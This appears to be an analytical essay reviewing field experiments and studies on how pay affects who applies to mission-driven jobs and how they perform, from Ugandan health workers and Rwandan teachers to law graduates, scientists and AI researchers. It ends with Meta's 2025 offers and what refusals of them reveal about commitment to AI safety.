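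Deserranno found that leaflets advertising higher earnings attracted 36% more applicants, about three per vacancy compared with about two. Deserranno classed women as prosocial if they had ever volunteered in health care. These women were less likely to apply when the leaflet advertised higher earnings, while women who had never volunteered in health care were more likely to.

In Uganda, some of the committed women never applied, so better screening could not have selected them. This kind of crowding out is worse than a fall in the share of committed applicants, which good screening can make up for.

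### Pay as a signal

Deserranno argues that the women knew little about the job, so they treated the pay as a signal and used it to guess what the job was for. Of the women who saw the low-pay leaflet, 40.3% thought the job put making money and other private goals ahead of social ones such as the community's health. The figure was 6.9 percentage points higher among those who saw the high-pay leaflet.

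In the model behind the Zambian study, more pay can never make anyone less willing to apply, because what the work is worth to a person doesn't depend on the salary. A signal changes that. The rule for applying becomes

pay + (how much the person cares × how much good they think the job does) > outside option.

Suppose a leaflet raises expected pay by $10 but lowers the good a woman thinks the job does from 10 units to 8. A woman who values each unit at $1 gains $10 and loses $2, so the job looks better to her. One who values each unit at $8 loses $16, so it looks worse. The leaflet makes the job less attractive to every woman who values a unit at more than $5. High pay therefore drives away the people who care most about the good a job does, even though they like money as much as anyone else.

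The shift in beliefs was fairly small. Slightly more than half of the women who saw the high-pay leaflet still didn't think the job put private goals first. High pay may also have suggested longer hours or more pressure to sell, which would put off some women for other reasons. But Deserranno measured beliefs about the job directly, and they moved in the direction the explanation requires.

After two years, the women recruited with the leaflet advertising high pay were also about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit than those recruited with the low-pay leaflet. J-PAL describes this as a 72% higher dropout rate, which implies that about 33% of the first group and 19% of the second had quit. The second group also carried out more checks on pregnant women and new mothers, and Deserranno estimates that the more prosocial recruits performed 17% better overall.

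These later results are harder to interpret than the applications. A woman who signs up expecting as much as 200,000 shillings a month and earns a small fraction of that has a good reason to quit, however much she cares about her neighbours' health. Some of the gap could come from disappointment with the pay. Prosocial women performed better, which supports Deserranno's account, but the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. In response to the results, BRAC now tells candidates more about volunteering and less about the money.

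### Selling medicine or giving it away

Deserranno's leaflets changed who applied. Another experiment in Uganda tested how pay affects people who already have the job. Wagner, Asiimwe and colleagues (2019) write in *The role of price and convenience in use of oral rehydration salts* that the salts are a cheap treatment that could prevent nearly all deaths from childhood diarrhoea, yet over half a million children were still dying of it each year. Health workers can get the salts to families by selling them door to door and keeping the profit, or by delivering them free.

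In *When Financial Incentives Backfire*, Wagner, Asiimwe and Levine (2020) randomly assigned health workers to sell medicine or give it away. Only the sellers earned more by working harder, yet they visited substantially fewer households. The likely reason, based on interviews, is that neighbours disapproved of health workers who tried to sell them medicine and appreciated those who gave it away.

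The experiment changed both the workers' reward and the price that families paid, so what looks like crowding out through effort, where a financial reward makes people work less, may be a response to the price. Sellers who expect most households to say no have little reason to visit them, even if they are just as interested in helping as before. A cleaner test would pay some workers for each free delivery and others nothing.

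An experiment in Sierra Leone came closer to that. *Financial Incentives in Multi-Layered Organizations* (Deserranno, Caria and colleagues, 2021) studied incentive payments in a large public health organisation and found that they increased health visits most when the worker and the supervisor shared them equally. Selling can also work well compared with having no health workers. *Reducing Child Mortality in the Last Mile* tested the whole Ugandan sales model, in which health promoters also received small payments for timely services, across 214 villages and found that it reduced deaths among children under five by 27%. So the Ugandan result is good evidence that charging families can ruin a health worker's relationship with them, but weaker evidence that money in general reduces the desire to help.

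### Rwanda: advertising one contract and paying another

An ordinary pay experiment mixes selection effects with treatment effects. In *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants*, Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) separated them by randomising teachers' pay twice, once before they applied and again after they started.

The first round covered 18 local job markets for primary school teachers in Rwanda. Advertisements in some markets offered every teacher a fixed top-up of 20,000 francs a year. Those in the others offered a bonus of 100,000 francs, about 15% of a year's salary, to the best fifth of teachers in each district. A one-in-five chance of 100,000 francs is worth 20,000 on average, so the offers differed in the form of pay but not in its average level. Half of a teacher's score came from pupils' test results and half from the teacher's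 own attendance, preparation and classroom teaching. The test half ranked pupils against others who had started at a similar level, so a teacher with a weak class could still win the bonus.

Once the new teachers were in their schools, Leaver and colleagues held a second, unannounced lottery to decide which schools would offer fixed pay and which the bonus. As a result, some teachers worked under a different scheme from the one they had applied for. To avoid cheating anyone, the researchers also gave 80,000 francs to every recruit who stayed for the year. Together with the fixed pay, this gave teachers who had hoped to win the 100,000-franc bonus but ended up on fixed pay the same 100,000 francs.

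In this design, if two groups of teachers work under the same contract but answered different advertisements, any difference between them is a selection effect. If they answered the same advertisement but work under different contracts, any difference is a treatment effect of pay.

The bonus attracted less generous people. Leaver and colleagues gave the recruits money that they could keep or spend on school supplies for pupils, and those who answered the bonus advertisements gave away about 10 percentage points less of it. But they taught no worse, and by the second year the estimated gain in pupils' learning from recruiting with the bonus was about 0.04 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero with only 18 job markets.

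Working for the bonus had a bigger effect. It raised pupils' learning by 0.11 standard deviations over the two years together and by 0.16 in the second year, which would move a pupil from the middle of the rankings to about the 56th percentile. Adding the selection effect brings the second-year total to 0.20. Teachers on the bonus contract were present 8 percentage points more often, taught somewhat better lessons and were no more likely to quit. There was only weak evidence that the bonus crowded out teachers' motivation once they were in the job, and any such effect clearly didn't outweigh the extra effort.

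The evidence from Rwanda suggests that people who score low on prosociality can still do a good job. Teachers who kept more of a windfall than their colleagues did could still teach well. But the bonus rewarded things the researchers could check, such as turning up and helping pupils to learn, so it is less clear what a selfish teacher would do in the parts of the job that nobody measures.

### Why the results differ

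| | Mexico | Uganda | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Full-time government post | Part-time, often seen as volunteering | Full-time teaching |
| What the advertisements varied | Salary, by a third | Earnings, from at least $2 to up to $59 a month | Fixed top-up or bonus, equal on average |
| Main measure of motivation | Questionnaire | Past health volunteering | Gift of real money |
| Effect on recruits' or applicants' motivation | No clear loss | Loss | Loss |
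| Performance of those recruited | Not measured | Worse with high pay | No worse with the bonus |

The size of the pay gap is probably part of the explanation. The higher Mexican salary was a normal wage for a government job, so an extra 1,250 pesos would not have led anyone to think the programme was no longer about helping poor communities. In Uganda, the top figure was almost 29 times the bottom one. Many people think of the role as volunteering, so the high figure may well have made it look like a sales job.

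Deserranno stresses that the position was new to the Ugandan women, who had to guess what it involved. The Mexican programme was also new in 2011, so novelty can't be the whole difference. But Mexican applicants knew they would be working for the federal government on a public programme, so they already knew much of what the Ugandan women had to guess. In Rwanda everyone already knew what a primary school teacher does, so applicants could learn little from the pay about whether the job helps children. The bonus probably attracted less generous teachers simply because people who care more about money find a large prize more appealing.

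The studies might also have agreed more if they had measured motivation in the same way. Mexico's reassuring result comes mainly from applicants' descriptions of themselves. The measures closest to Deserranno's are past charity work and volunteering. The higher Mexican salary attracted people with a weaker record of charity work but a similar record of volunteering, so Dal Bó and colleagues would have reported either a loss of motivation or no change, depending on which measure they relied on. Any claim about whether a lab's staff are "mission-driven" has the same problem, since the answer may depend on whether one asks about their beliefs, their donations or what they did before they joined.

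Hiring methods differed too. The Mexican program chose at random among people who passed the puzzle test, so its recruits should resemble its eligible applicants. The BRAC officer in Uganda usually had only two or three women to choose from. The Zambian panels had far more choice and hired equally generous recruits under both posters. More choice helps an employer only if committed people still apply, and higher pay seems to have kept some of them away in Uganda.

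### From village wages to lab salaries

The best-paid job in these experiments offered about $500 a month, which was good pay locally but less than many people in the region earned. None of the experiments tested a salary higher than almost anyone could earn elsewhere, as a frontier lab's may be, and the model in the Zambian study implies that the effects of pay change at that point. The Mexican experiment raised pay from the 65th to the 80th percentile of local wages, so it provides little evidence about the effects of pay at the 99th.

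Poverty also makes it harder to infer people's motives from the pay they accept. Only 14% of the Mexican applicants had a job when they applied. Someone without a job may turn down a low salary because they can't live on it, however much they care about public service. A programmer choosing between $200,000 and $500,000 can live comfortably on either, so their choice should depend more on what they value, though family costs and student debt still matter.

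The signalling result should apply most to employers that applicants know little about. Anthropic and OpenAI are famous, and a candidate can read their research and talk to people who work there before deciding what a safety role involves. This is harder to judge for a student who has just heard of AI safety, or for someone considering a new organisation. They might suspect that a very well-paid safety job mainly serves the company's commercial interests, or they might conclude that a lab which pays safety researchers as much as its other researchers must value their work. Researchers could test this by copying Deserranno's information experiment, showing people the same job description with different salaries and asking what they think the job is for. This would be cheap because they wouldn't have to hire anyone.

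The evidence on effort is less reassuring when applied to frontier labs. Rwandan teachers responded to the bonus by doing more of what it rewarded, and Leaver and colleagues had designed it to reward good teaching. Equity in a frontier lab rewards employees when the company's value rises. If safety researchers respond to incentives as the teachers did, their shares should encourage them to do work that helps the company succeed. That would include preventing an embarrassing failure, but it might not include producing a finding that forces the company to delay its best model.

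## Law graduates and scientists: choosing between mission and a richer employer

Most people in the pay experiments had few good jobs to choose from. Law graduates and scientists have more, and their choice is closer to the one people face in AI safety. They can work for a mission or use the same skills for an employer that pays far more.

### A lottery at a law school

Public interest lawyers work for legal aid offices, charities and similar employers, and usually earn much less than lawyers at corporate firms. Many American law students borrow heavily for their degrees, which gives them an obvious reason to join a firm. In *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice*, Field (2009) studied whether debt affects this choice at New York University's law school, which used a lottery to give admitted students one of two kinds of financial aid.

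In the loan package, the student borrowed the tuition and the school paid off the loan if the student worked in public interest law. In the tuition package, the school paid the tuition from the start, but the student had to reimburse it if they didn't go into public interest law. The table shows what each student would end up owing on a hypothetical tuition of $100,000, ignoring interest.

| | Takes a public interest job | Takes a corporate job |
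|---|---|---|
| Loan package | Nothing, because the school repays the loan | $100,000 to the lender |
| Tuition package | Nothing | $100,000 to the school |

Students with the tuition package went into public interest law at a rate roughly a third or more higher than students with the loan package, even though the two packages were worth the same. A student who cared only about money should have chosen the same career with either.

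Field attributes this to psychological responses to debt. A student with the loan package owes money all through law school, and may dislike that even if the school has promised to repay the loans. One with the tuition package goes into debt only by choosing a corporate job. Some students may also have doubted that the school would keep its promise, in which case they wouldn't have seen the two packages as equal.

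The experiment compares two ways of arranging the same financial penalty for joining a firm. It doesn't measure how strongly debt keeps people out of public interest law, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if students had half as much debt, or none.

### Who came to the school

The lottery also affected who enrolled. When the school announced the results before students had decided whether to come, those offered the tuition package were twice as likely to enrol. This selection effect complicates the comparison of careers, because the tuition package may have attracted students who were already surer that they wanted to do public interest work and would have been more likely to do it with either package. Holding the lottery after students enrol avoids this problem, as the second lottery did for teachers in Rwanda.

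Suppose a law school offers each package to 100 people. With the loan package, 40 enrol and 30% of them become public interest lawyers, which makes 12. With the tuition package, 80 enrol and 40% of them do, which makes 32. Most of the increase comes from enrolment, because the tuition package would have produced only 16 if 40 people had enrolled. But some of the extra students would otherwise have gone to another law school and become public interest lawyers anyway, so the total number of public interest lawyers rises by less than 20. An AI safety fellowship that counts how many of its alumni work in safety can overestimate its effect in the same way.

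### Replacing loans with grants

*Constrained After College* comes closer to measuring the effect of debt itself. In the early 2000s, a highly selective American university replaced the loans in its financial aid with grants. The study used this change to estimate how debt affects graduates' first jobs. It found that debt led graduates to choose jobs with substantially higher salaries and made them less likely to take low-paid public interest jobs.

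In the standard economic model, debt should matter only because it makes a person slightly poorer over a lifetime. For someone who expects to earn $2 million over a career, a $20,000 debt is 1% of those earnings, which is little reason to give up the job they want. A large effect of debt on job choice suggests that graduates can't easily borrow against their future income, or that they dislike owing money more than the model assumes. The policy may also have changed which students came to the university, as the tuition package did at NYU.

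Both studies suggest that money can move people out of mission-driven work without making them care less about the mission. A graduate with a loan may take the corporate job and still have the same values as a classmate without a loan.

### Public interest drift

More students enter law school wanting to do public interest work than go on to do it after graduating. Legal scholars call this public interest drift. Robert Stover followed students at the University of Denver for *Making It and Breaking It* (1989) and found that the share whose first choice was a public interest job fell from about a third at the start of law school to about a sixth by the end. Law school may change students' values, but other explanations are possible.

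Debt is one reason law students who planned on public-interest work may join corporate firms instead. Another is the supply of jobs, since corporate firms can recruit large numbers of graduates while a small charity may have no vacancy. Students may also change their plans without caring any less about the cause. Someone who arrives hoping to defend poor tenants may find out that the work is mostly paperwork, or that they are unusually good at tax law and enjoy it.

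A survey that asks students which job they want can't separate these explanations, because students answer with their debts and their chances of being hired in mind. It would be better to ask which job they would take if they had no debt and had offers for both at the same pay. If they still chose public interest work, that would be evidence against a change in values. If they switched to the corporate job, researchers would still need to find out whether they cared less about the clients or had learned something about the work.

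Ryan surveyed law students about their debts and career intentions in *Paying for Law School* and concluded that debt affects career choice. But career plans can also affect debt, because a student who already plans to join a corporate firm has less reason to avoid borrowing. Students also may not end up in the jobs they intend to take. The evidence from NYU is stronger on both counts, because a lottery decided who got which aid package and Field looked at where graduates went to work.

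Ryan's preferred remedy for the drift is Public Service Loan Forgiveness, a federal programme that cancels a person's remaining student loans after ten years of payments while working for a government or nonprofit. The NYU experiment suggests a weakness in that approach, because paying tuition up front worked better than the loan package. Loan forgiveness resembles the loan package, since the student has to carry the debt for years and trust that someone else will deal with it.

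This evidence doesn't show what share of the drift comes from values. Debt clearly explains some of it, and Field's result is too large to dismiss debt as a minor excuse. But a school's employment figures show only that a graduate became a corporate lawyer, not whether they stopped caring about public interest work, couldn't find a job in it or needed to repay a loan. Counts of safety researchers who move to capabilities work also don't show why they moved.

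### What biologists gave up to do science

Scientists face a different trade-off. Some companies let their researchers publish results and take part in the wider scientific community, while others want them to keep their results private and work on products. If scientists value that freedom, companies that offer it should be able to pay them less.

This is hard to see in ordinary salary data because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. The table gives a made-up example with two biologists.

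| | Offer with freedom to publish | Offer without it | Job accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger biologist | $90,000 | $120,000 | With freedom |
| Weaker biologist | $60,000 | $80,000 | Without it |

Each biologist would earn 25% less in the job that allows publishing than in the one that doesn't. But the jobs they accepted would show a salary of $90,000 with freedom to publish and $80,000 without, so someone who looked only at those jobs would wrongly conclude that companies pay extra to scientists who publish.

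For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern collected several job offers made to the same postdoctoral biologists, who have finished a PhD and work in temporary research posts. Comparing each person's offers with one another removes differences in ability, at least as employers see it. Offers with more scientific freedom came with lower pay, even when he left out offers from universities. This discount appeared only when he compared offers to the same person. In a 1999 version of the paper, he estimated the discount at about 25%.

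This is good evidence about pay, but it doesn't show how much any particular biologist cared about science. The estimate uses only biologists with several job offers, who may differ from those with one. Companies that encourage publishing may also offer other things biologists like, such as better colleagues or more secure jobs, so part of the lower pay could reflect those.

Accepting lower pay in return for publishing can also be selfish, because a paper shows other employers what its author can do. *The Price of Silence*, an earlier study by Sauermann and Roach of about 1,400 young life scientists, takes seriously the possibility that someone who accepts a pay cut to publish will want a higher salary later, or leave to get one.

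### Which scientists would give up publishing

Stern's method uses what employers offered. Sauermann and Roach asked scientists for the lowest salary they would accept for each of several imaginary company jobs that differed only in whether they allowed publishing. The difference between a scientist's answers measures how much pay they would give up to be able to publish. This method gives a figure for every respondent, including those who would never apply to a secretive company, but the answers are hypothetical, and respondents can say they would turn down a high salary without losing any money.

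Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work, and found that the pay they would want for giving up publishing varied widely. Some would refuse to give it up for almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would do so for no extra pay. Sauermann and Roach also found that some life scientists seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

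This is compatible with Stern's discount, because the market wage depends on how many people employers need. Imagine 100 scientists, 35 of whom don't care about publishing. Companies that ban it can hire 30 people without paying extra. If they want 60, they have to pay enough to attract the sixtieth, and unless they negotiate with each person separately, the 35 who don't care get the extra money too. So a wage gap between open and secretive companies doesn't mean that everyone at the secretive ones made a painful choice.

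In the 2014 survey, people wanted more extra pay to give up publishing if they sought recognition from their peers or wanted to contribute to society, and less if they cared more about money. People who rated their own ability highly and those at top universities also wanted more extra pay to give it up. They wanted higher salaries even at companies that allowed publishing, because they had better alternatives.

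For example, an able scientist might ask for $150,000 in a job that allows publishing and $190,000 in one that doesn't, while a less able scientist asks for $110,000 and $115,000. The able scientist would give up $40,000 a year to publish, compared with $5,000 for the other, but still costs more in either job. An employer that sees only the $150,000 salary could easily mistake the more committed scientist for the greedier one.

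The results also suggest that a company that restricts publishing will find it hardest to recruit able people and those who want their work to benefit society. This could matter for safety roles at frontier labs, since research on how models go wrong is often most useful when other labs and governments can read it. A lab that won't let safety researchers publish could end up with people who are willing to keep their findings secret, even if it pays well. Nobody has tested this, and some researchers might accept secrecy because they think publishing a result would be dangerous.

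Some of these differences exist before anyone takes a job. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industry cared less about academic science than those who preferred universities, and more about salary, access to resources and work closer to finished products. So when scientists in industry seem more commercially minded than professors, part of the difference is probably selection. But the comparison can't show how the students came to differ, and someone who has already decided to join a company may start to talk like the people who work there.

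### AI researchers who leave universities

AI researchers now face the same choice, with much more money involved. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked academic papers to American employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

The best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned at least about $595,000 a year in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. In universities, the threshold rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap therefore grew from about $294,000 to $1.5 million, and the true gap is probably larger because the records leave out gains on shares that people had not sold.

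The gap for ordinary researchers was much smaller. Between 2011 and 2021, men earned an average of $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women earned $113,000 and $77,000. Even this gap overstates what a typical professor gives up by staying, because the university averages include PhD students and part-time teachers.

More AI researchers left universities as industry pay rose. The share of academic AI researchers moving to industry each year rose from about 2.2% around 2010 to about 3.4% by the early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from 4.4% to 6.6%. After 2017, the growth in departures among younger researchers came entirely from moves to large, established companies. Roughly 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

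Pay is an obvious explanation, but these companies also had far more computing power and data than any university, which gave researchers who wanted to train large models a good scientific reason to leave. The students in Roach and Sauermann's study who preferred industry cared about both salary and resources, and in AI the same employers offer both. We can't tell from the rise in departures how many people would have left for the computing power alone.

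Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left for industry with similar ones who moved to another university. This is better than comparing them with people who stayed put, because everyone in both groups was willing to change jobs. Three years later, those who went to industry were earning 63% more than the others. Among scientists in general, the difference was 23%.

The comparison shows what people gained, which isn't the same as why they moved. Someone who left for better computers got the 63% too.

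### Who gets an offer

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied a cause of these moves that has little to do with what researchers want. They followed 150,000 computer scientists and found the same trend. Three years after finishing their PhDs, 5% of 2005 graduates worked for one of six big technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) and 26% had a tenure-track university post. For 2020 graduates, the figures were 11% and 15%.

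People who published at AI conferences were especially likely to join one of the six. That might be because the companies noticed their papers, or because people who wanted to work there chose to write that kind of paper. Because luck partly determines whether a borderline paper is accepted, Miserocchi and colleagues tested these explanations using decisions by the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers.

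The study covered about 18,000 people submitting to the conference for the first time, and compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar reviews, education and job histories. Among those not already at one of the six companies, acceptance raised the chance of working for one by 2.9 percentage points a year later, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. For students and postdocs, the increase reached 9.4 points after three years.

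Having a paper accepted by luck makes researchers easier for recruiters to find, but is unlikely to make them care more about money. Some of the rejected authors who stayed in universities would presumably have left too if a company had offered them a job. Staying at a university or a safety nonprofit is therefore weak evidence of commitment unless the person had a better offer.

Acceptance also affected men and women differently. Among students and postdocs, it gave men a lasting advantage in getting jobs at the six companies but not in getting tenure-track university jobs. For women it was roughly the reverse, with a 7-point increase in tenure-track jobs over the next year or two. Women may have been more interested in university careers, but Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities were also trying harder to recruit them.

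### What changes after the move

Researchers who moved to industry published much less. Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after the move, they wrote about 64% fewer papers and had 530% more patents than those who had moved between universities. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined the six companies with people who took tenure-track jobs, and found a 57% fall in publications after five years. The fall was smaller for AI papers, at 46%, and the people who joined companies became more likely to write highly cited ones.

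Company rules and different projects are a simpler explanation for the drop in publications than higher pay making scientists care less about open science. Publications dropped sharply when people changed employer, whereas a gradual change in values should reduce them gradually. Some of the drop may only reflect people publishing more than usual beforehand because they hoped to be hired.

Neither study tracked safety researchers separately, and both mostly cover years before the current labs paid their highest salaries. The six companies don't include OpenAI or Anthropic. Akcigit and colleagues argue that universities are well placed to do long-term work on alignment and safety, which companies may neglect for commercial reasons, but they don't test this with their data.

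The salary questions that Sauermann and Roach put to scientists would work well for AI safety. Researchers could ask people at a frontier lab for the lowest salary they would accept in a safety role and in a capabilities role with the same colleagues and computing power. Someone who answers $400,000 for safety and $700,000 for capabilities has a strong preference for safety work, while someone who gives the same figure for both has no preference.

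## Meta's 2025 offers and who turned them down

In the summer of 2025, Meta offered some researchers at rival labs many times what they were earning, and a lot of them said no. These were real offers, unlike the hypothetical jobs Sauermann and Roach had asked scientists about. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both presented the refusals as proof that their staff believed in the mission. But those staff also had good financial reasons to stay, and most of the people Meta wanted did capabilities work, so their choices are limited evidence about safety researchers.

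### The disputed $100 million

Meta was trying to catch up. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, call the release of its Llama 4 models disastrous and say it led Mark Zuckerberg to rebuild the company's whole AI organisation. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, largely to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and some of his best staff. Zuckerberg then tried to recruit researchers from other labs for Wang's new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

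Altman made the offers famous in mid-June on *Uncapped*, his brother's podcast. He said Meta had made giant offers to a lot of people at OpenAI, "like $100 million signing bonuses", and more than that in pay per year (Fortune, 2025). Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied at a staff meeting the following week. Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’* reports that he objected to the suggestion that Meta was doing this "for every single person". In a fuller account by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, Bosworth called the claim "just a lie" and said that Meta was paying a premium for a small number of leadership roles and that the $100 million was not a sign-on bonus. Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who went from OpenAI to Meta, also disputed the bonus, as Gerut (2025) reported in *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours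 cold water*.

Bosworth disagreed with Altman about how many people got such offers and how Meta would pay them, but he did not dispute that the offers existed. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a report in Wired that Bosworth told employees some new hires had been offered $100 million in total compensation. Both men also had an interest in their own version. A huge figure made the people who stayed at OpenAI look more loyal, while Bosworth was talking to Meta employees who might well resent newcomers earning so much more.

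How Meta paid the money matters for judging people's motives. Someone who gets $100 million on joining usually has much less reason to stay than someone who gets $25 million a year for four years and gives up the remaining payments by leaving. Even $25 million is about 60 times the median annual pay of a research scientist at Meta, which Fortune puts at $400,000, though Fortune's figure may leave out stock.

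Some packages were much larger than the one Altman and Bosworth argued about. Meta agreed to pay Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large AI models, $200 million over several years. Kan and colleagues write that Meta offered top researchers several hundred million dollars, and sometimes over $1 billion.

### Who accepted

On the podcast, Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. At the end of June, *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (Gurman and Wagner, 2025) reported that four researchers had joined Meta, including Jiahui Yu and Shuchao Bi. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) put the number at seven or more by August. Altman's claim could still be true, since it covered only the best people, but an OpenAI engineer, Cheng Lu, called the departures a "huge loss" and was disappointed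 that OpenAI's leaders hadn't kept the researchers (*Meta CTO confirms massive offers for top AI executives*, The Decoder, 2025).

Nobody has published a list of the people who got offers, so the share who refused is unknown. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both spoke of refusals in general terms and wanted their remaining staff to feel that staying was normal. The size of the refused offers is also unclear. Burleigh describes Anthropic employees turning down $100 million, but Amodei's own example was someone earning 10 times as much as an equally skilled colleague, which could be much less than $100 million.

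The best-known recruits had built models such as ChatGPT. The main exception is the group from Scale AI, which included people from its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Labs. Accepting Meta's money isn't good evidence against someone's commitment to safety, because a safety researcher might reasonably think that a company racing to catch up needed them more than their old employer did, and Meta would pay them the same whether or not they believed that.

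### "Missionaries will beat mercenaries"

After the first departures, Altman sent OpenAI's researchers a memo, which Wired obtained and Futurism's *Leaky Ship* quotes at length. He said he was proud of how "mission-oriented" the industry was, accepted that there would always be some mercenaries, and predicted that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". Venture capitalists have long used this contrast to describe founders, and Altman applied it to employees choosing between two very rich companies.

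Altman's prediction that OpenAI will win assumes that the people who stayed are missionaries and that missionaries do better work. His memo gives little support for either assumption. His main evidence was that Meta had failed to hire the people it most wanted and "had to go quite far down their list". If so, OpenAI should win because it kept the more able researchers, whatever their reasons for staying.

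In the same memo, Altman also told staff that OpenAI's stock had much more room to rise than Meta's and that the company was reviewing pay for the entire research organisation. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had already told staff that OpenAI was "recalibrating comp" and talking around the clock to people with offers, according to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*. Bosworth said OpenAI was also making counteroffers. Some of the people Altman called missionaries may therefore have stayed because of higher pay.

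TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’* accuses Altman of a double standard, in which high pay is mercenary at Meta but serves the mission at OpenAI. This is a little unfair, because a company can believe its employees are committed to its mission and still think it needs to pay them better. When a rival offers more, committed employees give up more by staying, and some will decide it is too much, so raising everyone's pay keeps more of them.

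The bigger problem is that stock options and a mission give people the same reason to stay. In *Sam Altman Says Meta Made ‘Crazy,’ ‘Giant’ Offers To Poach OpenAI Engineers*, Shanthi M reports that Altman said staff stayed because they thought OpenAI had a better chance of building superintelligence and might eventually be the more valuable company. Someone who cared only about money would also turn Meta down if they believed that.

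Results since then fit Altman's prediction fairly well but do little to confirm his reasons. In July 2026 Kan and colleagues described frontier AI as increasingly a race between two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which leaves Meta out. But Meta started well behind and had to rebuild its organisation while it was recruiting. Google was left out too, even though it hadn't staffed its lab in a single summer of giant offers.

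### Anthropic refuses to match

Amodei was firmer on pay than Altman. In Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025), he said that Meta had hired far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies, and that some of his staff "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". Anthropic assigns each new employee to a level and doesn't negotiate it. Amodei told the whole company that it would not respond to individual offers, because an employee Zuckerberg happened to pick shouldn't earn 10 times as much as the person next to them.

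This policy makes matching very expensive, because Anthropic would have to raise pay for everyone on the same level, including people with no other offer. Refusing to match also screens for people who prefer Anthropic at its current pay, since anyone who would stay only for Meta's pay leaves. OpenAI's counteroffers may have kept more researchers, but when someone stays after a large raise, a manager learns little about what they care about.

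Amodei argued that Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which he said can't be bought, and he mentioned selection effects. His point about selection is reasonable, since people who accept a huge offer probably care more about money, on average, than people who refuse the same one. But the effect should be weaker than in the experiments with job advertisements, where high pay can attract anyone who wants money. Meta chose whom to approach, so its offers could affect only who accepted.

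On another podcast, Cheeky Pint, Amodei explained more fully why people stayed. He credited both "true belief in the mission" and an expectation that Anthropic's shares would rise in value. This explanation is more believable than mission alone, but it makes the refusals much harder to interpret.

### What a refusal cost

The cost of refusing depended on what a researcher's existing shares might be worth. A hypothetical Anthropic researcher has $20 million of unvested shares, priced at the company's $61.5 billion valuation, and gets an offer from Meta of $100 million over four years. *'We Don't Negotiate'* (Shibu, 2025) reported that by the start of August Anthropic was close to raising money at a $170 billion valuation. Fortune reported that investors valued the company at $965 billion in 2026. The table leaves out salary, taxes and dilution from new shares.

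| Anthropic's valuation | Value of the shares | Compared with Meta's $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $61.5 billion | $20 million | $80 million less |
| $170 billion | $55 million | $45 million less |
| $965 billion | $314 million | $214 million more |

At the first valuation, the researcher seems to be giving up $80 million for the mission. At the second, they give up $45 million, and if they expect the shares to double again, they give up nothing. We therefore can't tell how much this person values the mission without knowing what they expected Anthropic to be worth. Nobody could be sure in 2025 that the shares would rise so far, so anyone who refused was taking a risk, but investors also take that kind of risk on a company they think will grow.

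Shares that have already vested shouldn't count in this sum, because the employee normally keeps them after leaving. They still make an offer easier to refuse, because a person who already owns $50 million of stock has less use for another $100 million than someone with a mortgage and no savings. An early employee and a recent one could therefore care equally about the mission and give Zuckerberg different answers.

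Even if a researcher gave up a lot of money by refusing Meta's offer, the refusal would show only that they preferred their own lab to Meta. A capabilities researcher who turns down $100 million to keep building more powerful models at Anthropic is very loyal to Anthropic, and whether that loyalty is good for safety depends on what Anthropic does.

### Retention figures

Burleigh supports Amodei's account with retention figures from a venture capital firm, SignalFire (2025). SignalFire calculated the share of people who were still at each company at the end of their second year, among those who had joined at least two years earlier. The last column of the table shows how many researchers and advanced engineers each company hired for every one who left, according to figures from the data company Zeki published by Fortune (2026). The Zeki figures are for 2025, except DeepMind's, which is for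 the third quarter of 2026.

| Company | Still there after two years | Hires per person leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 |

SignalFire published its figures on 20 May 2025, before the $100 million offers became public, so the figures can't show how staff responded. They come from LinkedIn profiles, which people often forget to update, and cover all employees. LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI staff separately, so Meta's 64% includes people who work on Instagram or sell advertising.

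The retention gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is tiny. If Anthropic had hired 200 people in the period, four more departures would have closed it. Those employees were also unusual because, according to Jackson (2025) in *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, they joined between 2021 and early 2023, when Anthropic was new and had little or no revenue. By 2026 it had 2,500 employees, most of whom must have joined later, when it was clearer that the shares could make them rich.

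High retention can also come from lock-in, which is stronger at a company whose shares are rising quickly. SignalFire seems to have become more cautious. In *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (August 2025), it left the new AI labs out of its comparison of how long engineers stay because they hadn't existed long enough.

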